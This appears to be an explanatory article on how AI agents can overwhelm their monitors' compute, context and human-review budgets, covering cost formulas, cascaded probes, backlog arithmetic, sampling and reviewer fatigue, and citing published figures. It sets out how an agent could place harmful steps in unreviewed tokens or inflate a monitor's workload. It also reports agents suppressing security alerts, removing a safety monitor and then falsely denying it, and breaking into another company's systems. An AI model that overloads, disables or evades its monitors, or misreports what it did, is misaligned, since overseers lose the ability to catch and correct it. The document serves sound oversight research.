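# Monitored AI Agents Exhausting Their Monitor's Compute Budget

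## What it means for an agent to exhaust its monitor

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that uses tools in a loop. It reads a task, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or stops for instructions. Agents increasingly change things as well as look things up. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which directly edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

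Companies that give agents such tools often also run a monitor, which is a separate system, usually another AI model, that reads the agent's activity and scores, flags or blocks it. People cannot do all of this reading themselves. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes human review of more than 10,000 lines of complex code by a superior programmer as impractical if not impossible. An AI monitor reads far faster but still has limits, and the agent largely determines how much there is to read. An agent exhausts its monitor when it produces more than the monitor can handle, so that some actions go unreviewed or are reviewed too late or too carelessly to matter.

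### A working monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of the company's most capable models at the time. It read the agent's whole transcript, which is the running record of messages, tool calls, tool results and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Transcript length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Model providers usually charge by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

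According to OpenAI, the monitoring system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local set-ups that the monitor did not yet reach. OpenAI ran several monitors, including older models, over each transcript, so it spent compute on reading the same text more than once. Escalation, which means passing a flagged action to a human reviewer, happened within 30 minutes for the more severe cases.

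The 99.9% is the share of traffic the monitor was supposed to read, and it covers only coding. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 and got a lower figure from a wider count. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the estimate that, for models of GPT-5.5's strength or above, only about 75% to 94% of what agents did inside the company fell within the monitoring system's scope. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. None of these figures measures whether the monitor would keep up if the traffic doubled.

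A synchronous monitor reviews each action before it takes effect, while the agent waits, whereas an asynchronous monitor reviews it afterwards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the system, OpenAI's coding monitor was asynchronous, and the version METR tested began reading only when the agent handed control back to the user. An agent that kept working therefore delayed its own review. The same test found that around 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unread between May and July, because the system did not review the points at which an agent compresses its earlier context. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws. These gaps came from how reviews were triggered, and the monitor might have had ample capacity to read the missing material.

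### What oversight can run out of

Monitor tokens are the most obvious limit, since every token the monitor reads or writes takes compute. Agents already produce a lot for it to read. According to OpenAI (2026), by mid-August the company's median researcher by agent usage was consuming more than $600 of model inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Having a monitor read any of that activity adds to the cost.

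Context length is a separate constraint, because a larger budget does not straightforwardly increase it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes sessions that run for hours, days or weeks, in which each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome the user would never have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire trajectory. But the longer the session, the less likely the monitor can read all of it at once.

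Synchronous review slows an agent down because the agent must stop for a verdict at every step, and its users notice the delay. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains that OpenAI runs its monitoring during training asynchronously, partly so that training need not wait for every investigation to finish. However, an asynchronously monitored agent can cause harm before the verdict arrives.

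Human attention is probably the scarcest of the four. Even when a monitor reads everything promptly, its alerts can go unreviewed. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that false alarms kept OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all its traffic. As of October 2026, only alerts from the training of frontier models could page someone at any hour. Alerts on other traffic went out during working hours, and paging was off altogether for the internal coding agents. The article also reports that METR found human review at Anthropic running days behind.

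### The definition

The review budget is the number of monitor tokens, the waiting time and the human reviewing hours that oversight may use in a given period. The context window also limits how much the monitor can read at once. An agent exhausts its monitor when its own conduct raises the demand for review above this budget.

An agent exhausts its monitor when two conditions hold. First, the demand *D* for at least one resource in a period must exceed the budget *B* for that resource. Spare monitor tokens do not make up for a missing human reviewer. Second, the agent's conduct must cause the shortfall, meaning that *D* would have stayed within the same budget if the agent had behaved as the operator planned. For example, a monitor might be able to read 100 million tokens a day when the operator expects its agents to produce 80 million. If the agents produce 160 million instead, 60 million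 (37.5%) go unread, even though the monitor works as well as it did before.

The definition of exhaustion doesn't depend on what the agent wants. The budget calculation is the same whether the agent is scheming or merely talkative, and intent is hard to establish even after the fact. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks, and by the company's account, which Diario TI summarises, most of the flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than adversarial intent. If the definition required a motive, the operator couldn't say whether exhaustion had happened until someone had established the agent's intent. Motive does matter later, when the operator has to guess what the unread part contains.

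### Failures that exhaustion is not

A monitor can read a harmful action in time and still fail to flag it. Diario TI reports that, in an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it saw the agent's chain of thought and about 50% when it did not. Reasoning that justified the action probably misled the monitor. A larger compute budget would have let the monitor read the same persuasive text more times. However, removing the reasoning also shortens the input, so length could account for some of the difference.

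Suppose a monitor misses a harmful step on page 400 of a transcript. Whether this counts as exhaustion depends on whether the monitor would have caught the same step in a short transcript. If so, the length caused the miss, and the case is exhaustion even though the monitor nominally read every page. If it would have missed the step at any length, the monitor was deceived or not good enough.

Agents can also disable or reconfigure the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* covers two such cases from October 2026. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the agent had taken a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications as well. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code,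 and afterwards wrongly denied it. These agents left actions unreviewed by reducing the oversight available, not by increasing the amount of review needed. Spare monitoring capacity doesn't help in such cases, and the remedy is to prevent agents from changing the monitor's settings.

Finally, the operator may cut the monitoring budget or never provide one. Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of part of its internal traffic, and Diario TI notes that the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations fell in that part. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from internal cybersecurity evaluations that had no misalignment monitors running. The agents did not cause either gap in monitoring. An operator can also increase the budget. In August, OpenAI announced that it was putting significantly more compute into reading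 its models' chains of thought.

In practice, operators and agents both contribute to shortfalls. If an operator budgets for 80 million tokens while knowing that usage doubles every few months, and the agents then produce 160 million, it would be odd to blame the agents for the whole shortfall. The definition takes the operator's planning assumption as given, so the less reasonable that assumption is, the less fair the definition is to the agents.

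### Hard cases

An agent can exhaust its monitor while doing an honest task. Suppose someone asks it to find an intermittent fault in a large system, and it runs the test suite 3,000 times and prints everything. If this pushes demand over the monitor's budget, it counts as exhaustion, though this does not blame the agent. The task accounts for some of the load, since any competent agent might have needed many runs, but the agent probably did not need to print every line of each one. The monitor cannot separate the necessary output from the rest without reading it all, and it lacks the capacity to do that, so whoever sizes the monitor has to allow for both.

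A thousand agents that share one monitor can together overload it even if each stays well within reasonable bounds. Comparing each agent's actual conduct with its planned conduct would then imply that no single agent caused the overload, because removing any one of them would not end it. It is more sensible to read "the agent" as everything that draws on the same review budget. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, makes a related point about scale, that detecting a problem in one agent's record is different from raising working alerts across millions of them. The closest real parallel involves an internal software-package service at OpenAI, not a monitor. OpenAI states in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that sustained high-volume agent activity made this service unavailable late on 4 July 2026. A shared monitor is exposed to the same kind of load, and capping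 each agent separately will protect it only if the caps add up to less than its review capacity.

The hardest case is an agent that became verbose only because nothing in training penalised verbosity. It has no plan, and the length serves no purpose, but the agent still counts as exhausting its monitor because the habit is part of its conduct, whatever the origin. Training could also favour length because it defeats review, without any intention being involved. This would happen if a model earned less reward whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving, and the monitor caught less in long transcripts. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, so as not to teach models to hide misconduct. This also removes the incentive to evade the monitor through length. But the same rule keeps the monitor's compute use out of the reward,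 so it does not discourage verbosity that arises for other reasons. A direct penalty on long reasoning might, but it could also reduce the text on which the monitor most depends.

### The four-premise argument

The worry about a capable and uncooperative agent can now be put as an argument:

1. Review capacity is finite, and each review costs something.
2. The agent determines how much there is to review.
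3. What the monitor does not review in time proceeds anyway.
4. The agent can place a harmful step among the unreviewed ones.
5. Therefore, the agent can obtain unreviewed harmful actions.

Premise 2 must mean that the agent can push the monitor's workload past its compute budget. If the agent could raise the workload only slightly, without nearing the budget, the conclusion would not follow. The conclusion concerns only what an agent can do, not whether any agent has done it or is inclined to. In the incidents described above, agents weakened a monitor or acted where none was running, rather than exhausting the budget of a running monitor.

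Premise 4 is also not strictly necessary, because the first three premises already give the operator a problem. If an agent scatters ten harmful steps with no regard for what gets read, the monitor that leaves 37.5% of the tokens unread will miss between three and four of them on average. Premise 4 makes the problem much worse, because an agent that can place its harmful steps in the unread tokens gets all ten through.

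Reducing the compute needed for review addresses premise 1. No defence makes capacity infinite, but a cascade lets the same capacity cover more work by having a low-compute monitor read everything and pass only doubtful cases to one that uses more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this type. It starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. However, frontier training runs and internal coding traffic go straight to the model-based reviewer, so the probes save no compute on some of the most sensitive work.

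Rate limits make premise 2 false, because an agent no longer determines the size of the workload if the operator caps how much it may do, or cause to be reviewed, in a given time. The premise also concerns control over timing. OpenAI is moving towards checking its frontier training runs and internal coding agents at least every 30 minutes, in which case the agent would not control when checks happen but would still control how much there is to review.

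An operator can make premise 3 false by holding back unreviewed actions (a fail-closed rule) instead of letting them through (a fail-open rule). OpenAI promised a similar rule after the Hugging Face incident. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that staff would get an alert within 30 minutes and that unresolved issues would automatically pause the work. In late October, Diario TI still described a pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes as being in preparation, though some critical alerts could already pause a workload. But these pauses are triggered by alerts, and an action that no monitor has read doesn't raise one. They therefore address overloaded human reviewers but not an overloaded monitor.

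The operator can counter premise 4 by making the selection of items for review unpredictable. OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes do not flag. If each item is selected independently, a single harmful item that the probes miss has a 95% chance of escaping further review, while the chance that twenty such items all escape is about 36%. Random selection is therefore much better at exposing an agent that misbehaves repeatedly than one that needs to do so only once.

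## What monitoring costs and how the agent's conduct sets the bill

The argument's first premise, that review capacity is finite and each review uses some of it, is hard to dispute. How much it matters depends on how much compute a review takes relative to the work it covers, and published figures range from about a hundred-millionth of the agent's compute to about a hundred times it. Almost any busy agent could exhaust a monitor at the high end of that range, but no agent plausibly could at the low end.

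### The cost formula

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for what an AI monitor costs per transcript. They built it for monitors that look for misuse, but it fits any monitor that reads text. In slightly simpler notation:

Cost = *p* × Σ *r*ₜ + *q* × *s* × Σ *w*ₜ

Both sums run over the points *t* at which the monitor gives a verdict. At each point it reads *r*ₜ tokens at a price of *p* each and writes *w*ₜ tokens, usually a short rationale and a suspicion score, at a price of *q* each. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a monitor may judge the same material several times and average the results. The number of samples per score is *s*.

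The operator sets most of these terms by choosing the monitor model, how much of the transcript it sees, how often it gives a verdict and how many samples it takes. Pramod and colleagues averaged five samples for the prompted monitors they ran on their own hardware and took one from each of two commercial models. They estimate that token prices differ by roughly a factor of ten between model tiers, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning multiplies the monitor's output by ten to a hundred. The agent determines the number and length of its messages. A longer message raises *r*ₜ, and an extra message usually adds another verdict to both sums.

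The formula multiplies only the written tokens by *s*, which is correct if the monitor reads its input once and generates several answers from it. If a provider charges for the input again with every sample, *s* multiplies the input tokens too.

Spending more on written reasoning can also buy nothing. One of the monitor models, Qwen3.6, reasoned at length by default and used up its output allowance before it reached a score. It wrote 13,900 tokens per transcript instead of 3,900, and its AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. (The AUC is the probability that a harmful transcript scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.)

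### Why rereading grows with the square

A per-message monitor reads each message once. If a transcript has *n* messages of *m* tokens each, the monitor reads *nm* tokens, and twice as many messages take twice as much compute.

A cumulative monitor rereads the whole transcript so far at every verdict. It reads *m* tokens at the first message, 2*m* at the second and *nm* at the last. The total is *m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *mn*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *n*. For messages of 500 tokens:

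| Tokens read | 200 messages | 400 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Per-message monitor | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Cumulative monitor, verdict at every message | 10.05 million | 40.1 million |
| Cumulative monitor, verdict at every tenth message | 1.05 million | 4.1 million |

By the 200th message, the cumulative monitor reads as much for one verdict as the per-message monitor reads over the whole transcript. Splitting the same 100,000 tokens into 400 messages of 250 tokens would make the cumulative monitor read 20.05 million tokens, about twice as many as with 200 messages. An operator can avoid this by triggering a verdict after a fixed number of tokens instead of after each message.

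Judging only every tenth message cuts the monitor's reading by about nine-tenths, but the reading still grows quadratically and the verdicts come later. Pramod and colleagues mark a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until the action that completes the harm. The median window is 10 messages when a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and two when the harmful instruction arrives inside a tool result. A monitor that judges every tenth message would judge one inside a two-message window only about one time in five.

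Operators accept the quadratic growth in compute because context helps monitors catch attacks. With Gemma 4 as the monitor model and thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, the cumulative monitor that judged the agent's actions caught 94% of the split-up attacks, while the per-message monitor caught 78%. The transcripts are synthetic and mostly far shorter than a day's work by a coding agent. Pramod and colleagues caution that the gap in compute is usually smaller than the worst case, since monitors often judge only some messages and real messages vary in length.

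A smaller monitor model lowers *p* and *q* instead. On the split-up attacks, cumulative monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On instructions hidden in tool results, the AUC of the action-judging version fell from 0.98 at 27 billion parameters to 0.81 at 2 billion, so a smaller model is a reasonable choice only for some threats.

### What caching changes

A cumulative monitor repeatedly reads much of the same text. A provider can store the intermediate results of processing that text and reuse them when the next request begins with it. In the 200-message example, the monitor would then process 100,000 tokens afresh and take the other 9.95 million from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the reading costs as much as 1.095 million fresh tokens, about a ninth of the uncached price. At 400 messages it costs as much as 4.19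 million fresh tokens, nearly four times as much for twice the messages, so caching at a fixed discount lowers the price but the growth is still quadratic.

For an operator with its own hardware, the monitoring bill depends on computation rather than token prices. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) counts the computation per token as twice the number of parameters the model uses for it, plus an attention term that, in ordinary attention layers, grows with the length of the preceding text. With caching, the monitor doesn't have to process old tokens again, but each new token must still attend to everything before it, so part of the total computation grows with the square of the transcript's length. That part is small for short transcripts and matters more as they lengthen.

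Caching also works only while the earlier text stays the same. If the agent's software compresses its earlier context and the monitor reads the compressed version, it has to process that version from the start. Stored results also take up memory and may not be kept, so an asynchronous monitor that returns to a transcript hours later may have to process it all again.

### The amplification factor

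The amplification factor, *A*, is the monitoring cost that an agent's activity causes, divided by the cost of that activity. If an agent uses $100 of compute and the monitor uses $20 to review the result, *A* is 0.2. An agent that spends *S* in a period causes *A* × *S* of monitoring cost, which exceeds *B*, the compute part of the review budget, when *S* is greater than *B*/*A*.

Suppose an operator budgets $20 of monitoring for every $100 of agent compute. If the agent's conduct raises *A*, the monitoring needed per dollar of agent compute, from 0.2 to 0.5, the demand rises to $50 and 60% of it goes unmet, even though the agent has spent no more than before. Monitoring falls short whenever *A* exceeds the ratio the operator budgeted for, whether or not *A* is above 1. An operator that budgeted for 0.2 falls short at 0.3, while one that budgeted for 3 can cover *A* = 3. The agent pays for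 none of the monitoring, and often one operator pays for both the agent and the monitor, so the agent is limited by its compute allowance.

A cumulative monitor and the agent it watches both reread the conversation at each step, so the total number of tokens each reads grows with the square of the transcript's length. If they cache equally well, *A* stays roughly level as the transcript grows. It rises when the agent's software caches and the monitor's does not. Over 200 messages, such an agent processes about 100,000 fresh tokens and the monitor 10.05 million, a ratio of 100.5, which rises to 200.5 at 400 messages. Even if the monitor's tokens cost a hundredth as much as the agent's, its bill would match the agent's at 200 messages and be double at 400. Caching on the monitor's side therefore saves money and helps keep the monitor from exhausting its budget.

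### Measured costs

Fayyazi and colleagues measured both sides of this ratio. Their agents did simulated workplace tasks in which one fact, such as a policy line or a ticket's status, decided whether an action was authorised. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, read the history and the agent's reasoning, then reasoned before giving a verdict on the proposed action. The comparison covers 3,424 actions by four open-weight agents, whose parameters anyone can download.

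| Agent | Parameters used per token | Monitor compute ÷ agent's turn, uncached | Same, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 108 | 64 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3.8 billion | 83 | 41 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 26.5 billion | 16 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.6 billion | 7 | 4.0 |

The monitor uses nearly the same amount of compute for every agent. The ratios differ mainly because gpt-oss and Gemma-4 use only a small part of their parameters for each token, while the monitor uses 25.6 billion. Caching cuts the monitor's compute only by about half, because it doesn't reduce the compute used for the monitor's reasoning, which takes about 1,800 tokens per verdict. By the paper's accounting, that reasoning makes up roughly 70% to 85% of the monitor's compute with caching. In this setting, an operator would save more compute by shortening the reasoning than by improving the cache.

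The monitor took 33 seconds to reach a verdict on one H100, a data-centre GPU, when it handled one case at a time. The gpt-oss agent's own turn took 5.8 seconds, so waiting for each verdict would make a turn take almost seven times as long. Processing 24 cases together cut the monitor's compute to about 3.2 GPU-seconds per verdict, or around 1,100 verdicts an hour. A gpt-oss agent running continuously would propose around 620 actions an hour, so one monitoring GPU could keep up with fewer than two such agents.

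Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a linear readout, the simplest kind of activation probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the agent's model already computes. Scoring an action took between 56,000 and 133,000 arithmetic operations, about a hundred-millionth of the number in the agent's turn, and 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor. Scoring took 32 to 97 milliseconds if the operator had to run an extra pass of the agent's model to obtain the activations. At the moment of decision, the readout was about as accurate as the text monitor, with an AUC of 0.941 against the monitor's 0.944. The text monitor did better, with 0.949 against 0.916, when the comparison was with the same action in a setting that authorised it.

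These ratios are probably a poor guide to how much compute monitoring would take at a frontier developer. The agents are small, two of them use especially little compute, and a developer would often monitor a compute-intensive agent with a model that uses less. The histories are also short, because the monitor handled only about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens per action, including its own reasoning. In a session that lasts days, reading would take a larger share of the compute and caching would save more. The researchers calculated the operation counts from the models' architecture and measured the length of the monitor's reasoning on only 24 cases. The readout needs access to the agent's internals, and nobody in the study trained an agent to evade it.

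### What developers report paying

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". That figure covers the activation probes, which run on every token the model produces, and the more compute-intensive automated investigators behind them.

That percentage is relative to the compute that the monitored models use to generate their output. It excludes OpenAI's unmonitored activity and the compute used to update a model during training. At the time, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. In the terms above, *A* averages about 0.2 and is well above that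 for some workloads.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) extended misalignment monitoring to the public deployment of Astra-class models without giving a new percentage. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, relays OpenAI's later description of that monitoring as requiring significant compute, again without a number. The August estimate may not hold for deployment, because customers' traffic could trigger the compute-heavy investigators more or less often than training does.

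Anthropic's figures come from a different kind of monitor, its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which screen conversations for attempts to talk its model, Claude, into harmful answers. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. It estimated the overhead by counting the tokens each classifier reads and writes, using average lengths from 1,000 real exchanges. The input classifier writes a single token and the output classifier writes none, so nearly all of the extra compute goes to reading. *Exstill* reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute and reduced successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% on a synthetic test set.

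The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), puts a linear probe on Claude's own activations in front of a small external classifier. The probe screens all traffic and sends only what it flags to a second stage, which averages the outputs of the probe and the classifier. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic estimates the overhead at roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The drop from about 23% to about 1% shows how much compute screening can save when chat traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. It does not show how much compute is needed to monitor an agent for misconduct, which requires judging long sequences of actions, with far less reason to treat most of them as clearly harmless.

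### How a cascade saves compute

Anthropic's newer system and OpenAI's multistage monitor are both cascades. Let *c*₁ be the compute the first stage uses per action, *c*₂ the compute the second stage uses per action, and *f* the fraction of actions the first stage passes on. The average compute per action is then *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂. If the first stage is a probe that uses negligible compute and the second uses ten times the compute of the agent's turn, an *f* of 2% gives an overhead of 20%. If running a second stage on all traffic would add 23.7% to inference compute, running it on 4% would add just under 1%. Developers may have reached their figures with quite different combinations of these values, but the arithmetic shows why a small *f* matters more than a second stage that uses little compute.

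*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of screening inputs with a lightweight first check to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection. Their first layer used little compute to reject most of the negative examples, leaving the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. The paper also cites a finding by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that a probe followed by a language-model classifier keeps most of the classifier's performance while using not much more compute than the probe alone.

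Cascades differ in which cases they pass to later stages. In Anthropic's, the first stage escalates whatever it flags. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) instead chains increasingly complex probes and continues only while the current one is uncertain, so a confident verdict of either harmful or harmless ends the check early. On one 27-billion-parameter model, this gave similar accuracy to running the full probe every time, at a fraction of the compute. In this second design, an agent doing unusual but harmless work adds to the load on later stages even if the work doesn't look especially dangerous.

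*Exstill* points out a drawback of this saving, which is that the strong classifier receives only what the lightweight screen flags. The screen can miss a lot when it encounters an unfamiliar kind of harm. Fayyazi and colleagues tested the readout from their workplace tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. The readout flagged only 7% of the harmful calls by gpt-oss, apparently because the agent mistook the planted instructions for its user's. After the researchers refitted the readout on 29 of the benchmark's tasks, it flagged 89%.

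### When harmless actions look doubtful

In a cascade, the first premise poses almost no problem for the first stage. A readout that uses a hundred-millionth of the compute of the agent's turn, and runs on numbers the agent's model already computes, will keep pace with the agent almost whatever it does. The limit on capacity moves to the second stage, where the load depends on *f*, which in turn depends on what the agent does. If the first stage flags many harmless actions as doubtful, the second can still run out of compute.

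The AgentDojo runs show how much the monitoring load can differ between agents. With the refitted readout, the gate flagged 2.8% of 14,674 actions by Gemma-4 and 16% of 4,078 actions by gpt-oss. In those runs, the gate changed the agent's next step instead of calling another monitor. If it had sent flagged actions to a second stage, that stage would have received 28 per thousand actions from Gemma-4 and 160 per thousand from gpt-oss. A second stage with capacity for 30 per thousand could review all of Gemma-4's flagged actions but would leave 130 per thousand unreviewed for gpt-oss. Some of the extra flags were justified, since the planted instructions succeeded more often against gpt-oss.

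Pramod and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about harmless activity. They took the openings of harmful transcripts and had the agent refuse at the first harmful step, which kept the transcripts harmless. They had set the monitors to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals, and on nearly all models a cumulative monitor that judged the content of the conversation flagged 82% to 99%. The flag rate can therefore exceed the rate measured on ordinary traffic. An operator who had planned the next stage's capacity for a 10% flag rate could face three to ten times the expected load if all traffic consisted of such refusals, though they would normally be a small minority. The test did not involve an agent trying to raise the flag rate.

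An operator can reduce escalations by raising the threshold, but some monitors' scores are too coarse to allow much adjustment. The monitors in the study scored suspicion from 1 to 10, and if many harmless transcripts get the top score, no threshold can exclude them without excluding everything. When the permitted flag rate fell from 10% to 2%, five of the six combinations of core monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no workable threshold. A probe gives finer scores, so the operator can set the threshold almost anywhere, but each increase also lets more harmful actions pass without a second reading. The operator could instead give the second stage enough capacity to read every transcript, but that would give up the saving from reading only some of them.

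The workload for human reviewers at the end of a cascade also varies with the agent. In one version of the gate that Fayyazi and colleagues tested, the first flag in a task steered the agent and each later flag went to an approver. On authorised tasks, gpt-oss averaged 0.015 approval requests per task and Muse averaged 0.51. A model standing in as approver passed about a quarter of all requests to a person. At that rate, a thousand authorised tasks would require about four human decisions with gpt-oss and nearly 130 with Muse.

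## Many harmless actions: backlog, thinner sampling and tired reviewers

An agent can add to its monitor's workload just by taking more harmless actions. This is the simplest case of the second premise, that the agent determines how much there is to review. The effect depends on how the operator has set up the review. A monitor that must read every action can fall behind. If it reads a fixed number of actions, it covers a smaller share of them. If it can read everything on time, it raises more false alarms, which people then have to check.

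### Backlog

Suppose a monitor can review 100 actions a minute and normally receives 60. For half an hour, its agents produce 160 a minute. The backlog of unreviewed actions grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,800. If the monitor reviews actions in the order they arrive, an action at the end of the half-hour waits 18 minutes for a verdict. Once the agents return to 60 a minute, the monitor can reduce the backlog by 40 a minute, so it needs another 45 minutes to catch up.

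For a surge that lasts *T* minutes, with *a* actions arriving per minute, a capacity of *c* and a normal rate of *b*:

- backlog at the end of the surge = (*a* − *c*) × *T*
- longest wait = backlog ÷ *c*
- time to clear = backlog ÷ (*c* − *b*)

The spare capacity, *c* − *b*, has a large effect on recovery. If the normal rate were 90 a minute instead of 60, the same 1,800 actions would take three hours to clear. (Waits also lengthen before the monitor reaches full capacity, because work arrives unevenly.)

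A surge also delays actions that arrive after it ends. In the example, 4,800 actions arrive during the half-hour surge and another 2,700 arrive while the monitor catches up. Those 2,700 may come from agents that played no part in the surge. If the agents kept producing 160 actions a minute for a whole day, the monitor would end the day 86,400 actions behind, and the last action would wait more than 14 hours.

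With asynchronous review, the agent's actions take effect while they wait to be reviewed. Synchronous review limits the backlog, because an agent that stops for a verdict at every step can have only one action waiting. A backlog of 1,800 actions would then require 1,800 idle agents. This preserves oversight but delays the agents' work, so the operator may be tempted to relax the review.

### Thinner sampling

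An operator without the budget to review every action may review a fixed number each day. Five hundred reviews cover 10% of 5,000 actions but only 1% of 50,000. No backlog forms and the monitoring bill stays the same, so the operator may not notice any change. But the chance that a random sample includes one particular harmful action falls from 10% to 1%. If there are 20 harmful actions, the chance of sampling at least one falls from about 88% to about 18%.

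The operator can keep the chance constant by reviewing a fixed share instead, as OpenAI does with a random 5% of the traffic its probes do not flag. The number of reviews then rises with the volume, so the operator again faces either a larger bill or a backlog.

Thinner sampling does much less damage to measurement. If 2% of an agent's actions break some rule, 500 random reviews will find about ten of them whether the agent took 5,000 actions or 50,000, and the estimate of the rate will be about equally precise. An operator can therefore still learn how an agent usually behaves, but it loses the ability to find a rare action unless it can pick out suspicious ones.

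### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose the monitor reads everything on time but wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. If the agents take 100,000 harmless actions, it sends 1,000 of them to human reviewers. At ten minutes each, those cases would take 21 people a full working day.

Suppose there are also ten harmful actions, and the monitor catches nine. The reviewers receive 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are genuine. If the number of harmless actions rises to a million, they receive 10,009 alarms, of which fewer than 0.1% are genuine, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. The monitor would have to cut its false alarms to about one per 11,000 harmless actions for half the alarms in the first case to be genuine.

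Computer security specialists have worked on this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, which are software that looks for attacks in network activity. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites earlier work in which over 90%, and sometimes as many as 99%, of these systems' alarms were false.

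Operators can mute the rules that raise the most false alarms, but they may forget to unmute them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. A few weeks of heavy but harmless agent activity could therefore leave a monitor permanently less sensitive.

### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

The arithmetic so far assumes that the quality of a human review doesn't depend on how many came before it. Turan (2026) drops that assumption for coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets actions below a threshold run automatically and escalates the rest to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set leans towards hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that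 look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Anthropic's language model Haiku scored the ambiguous ones.

Turan then assumed a fatigue curve. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, after ℓ escalations, is:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. When *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 escalations. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each escalation until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

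Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways, because the guard may run them automatically or the tired reviewer may approve them. Escalating more reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. In the simulation, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated some actions but not all:

| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when escalating everything |
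|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even at the best escalation rates, many dangerous actions got through, because the guard was bad at telling them from safe ones. To escalate every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly every safe one too. An operator who counts a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm should escalate almost everything if the reviewer never tires, but should escalate fewer actions if the reviewer does tire.

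The reversal follows almost directly from the curve. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through a queue of 125, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 will miss about half of them, close to the 57% in the table. Turan describes the finding as a modelling result and does not claim to have observed it in people.

### Two guards under a flood

Turan also simulated one malicious action arriving after a run of harmless ones, with the reviewer's capacity set to 25. Of the two guards, one escalates 88% of routine actions and the other 26%.

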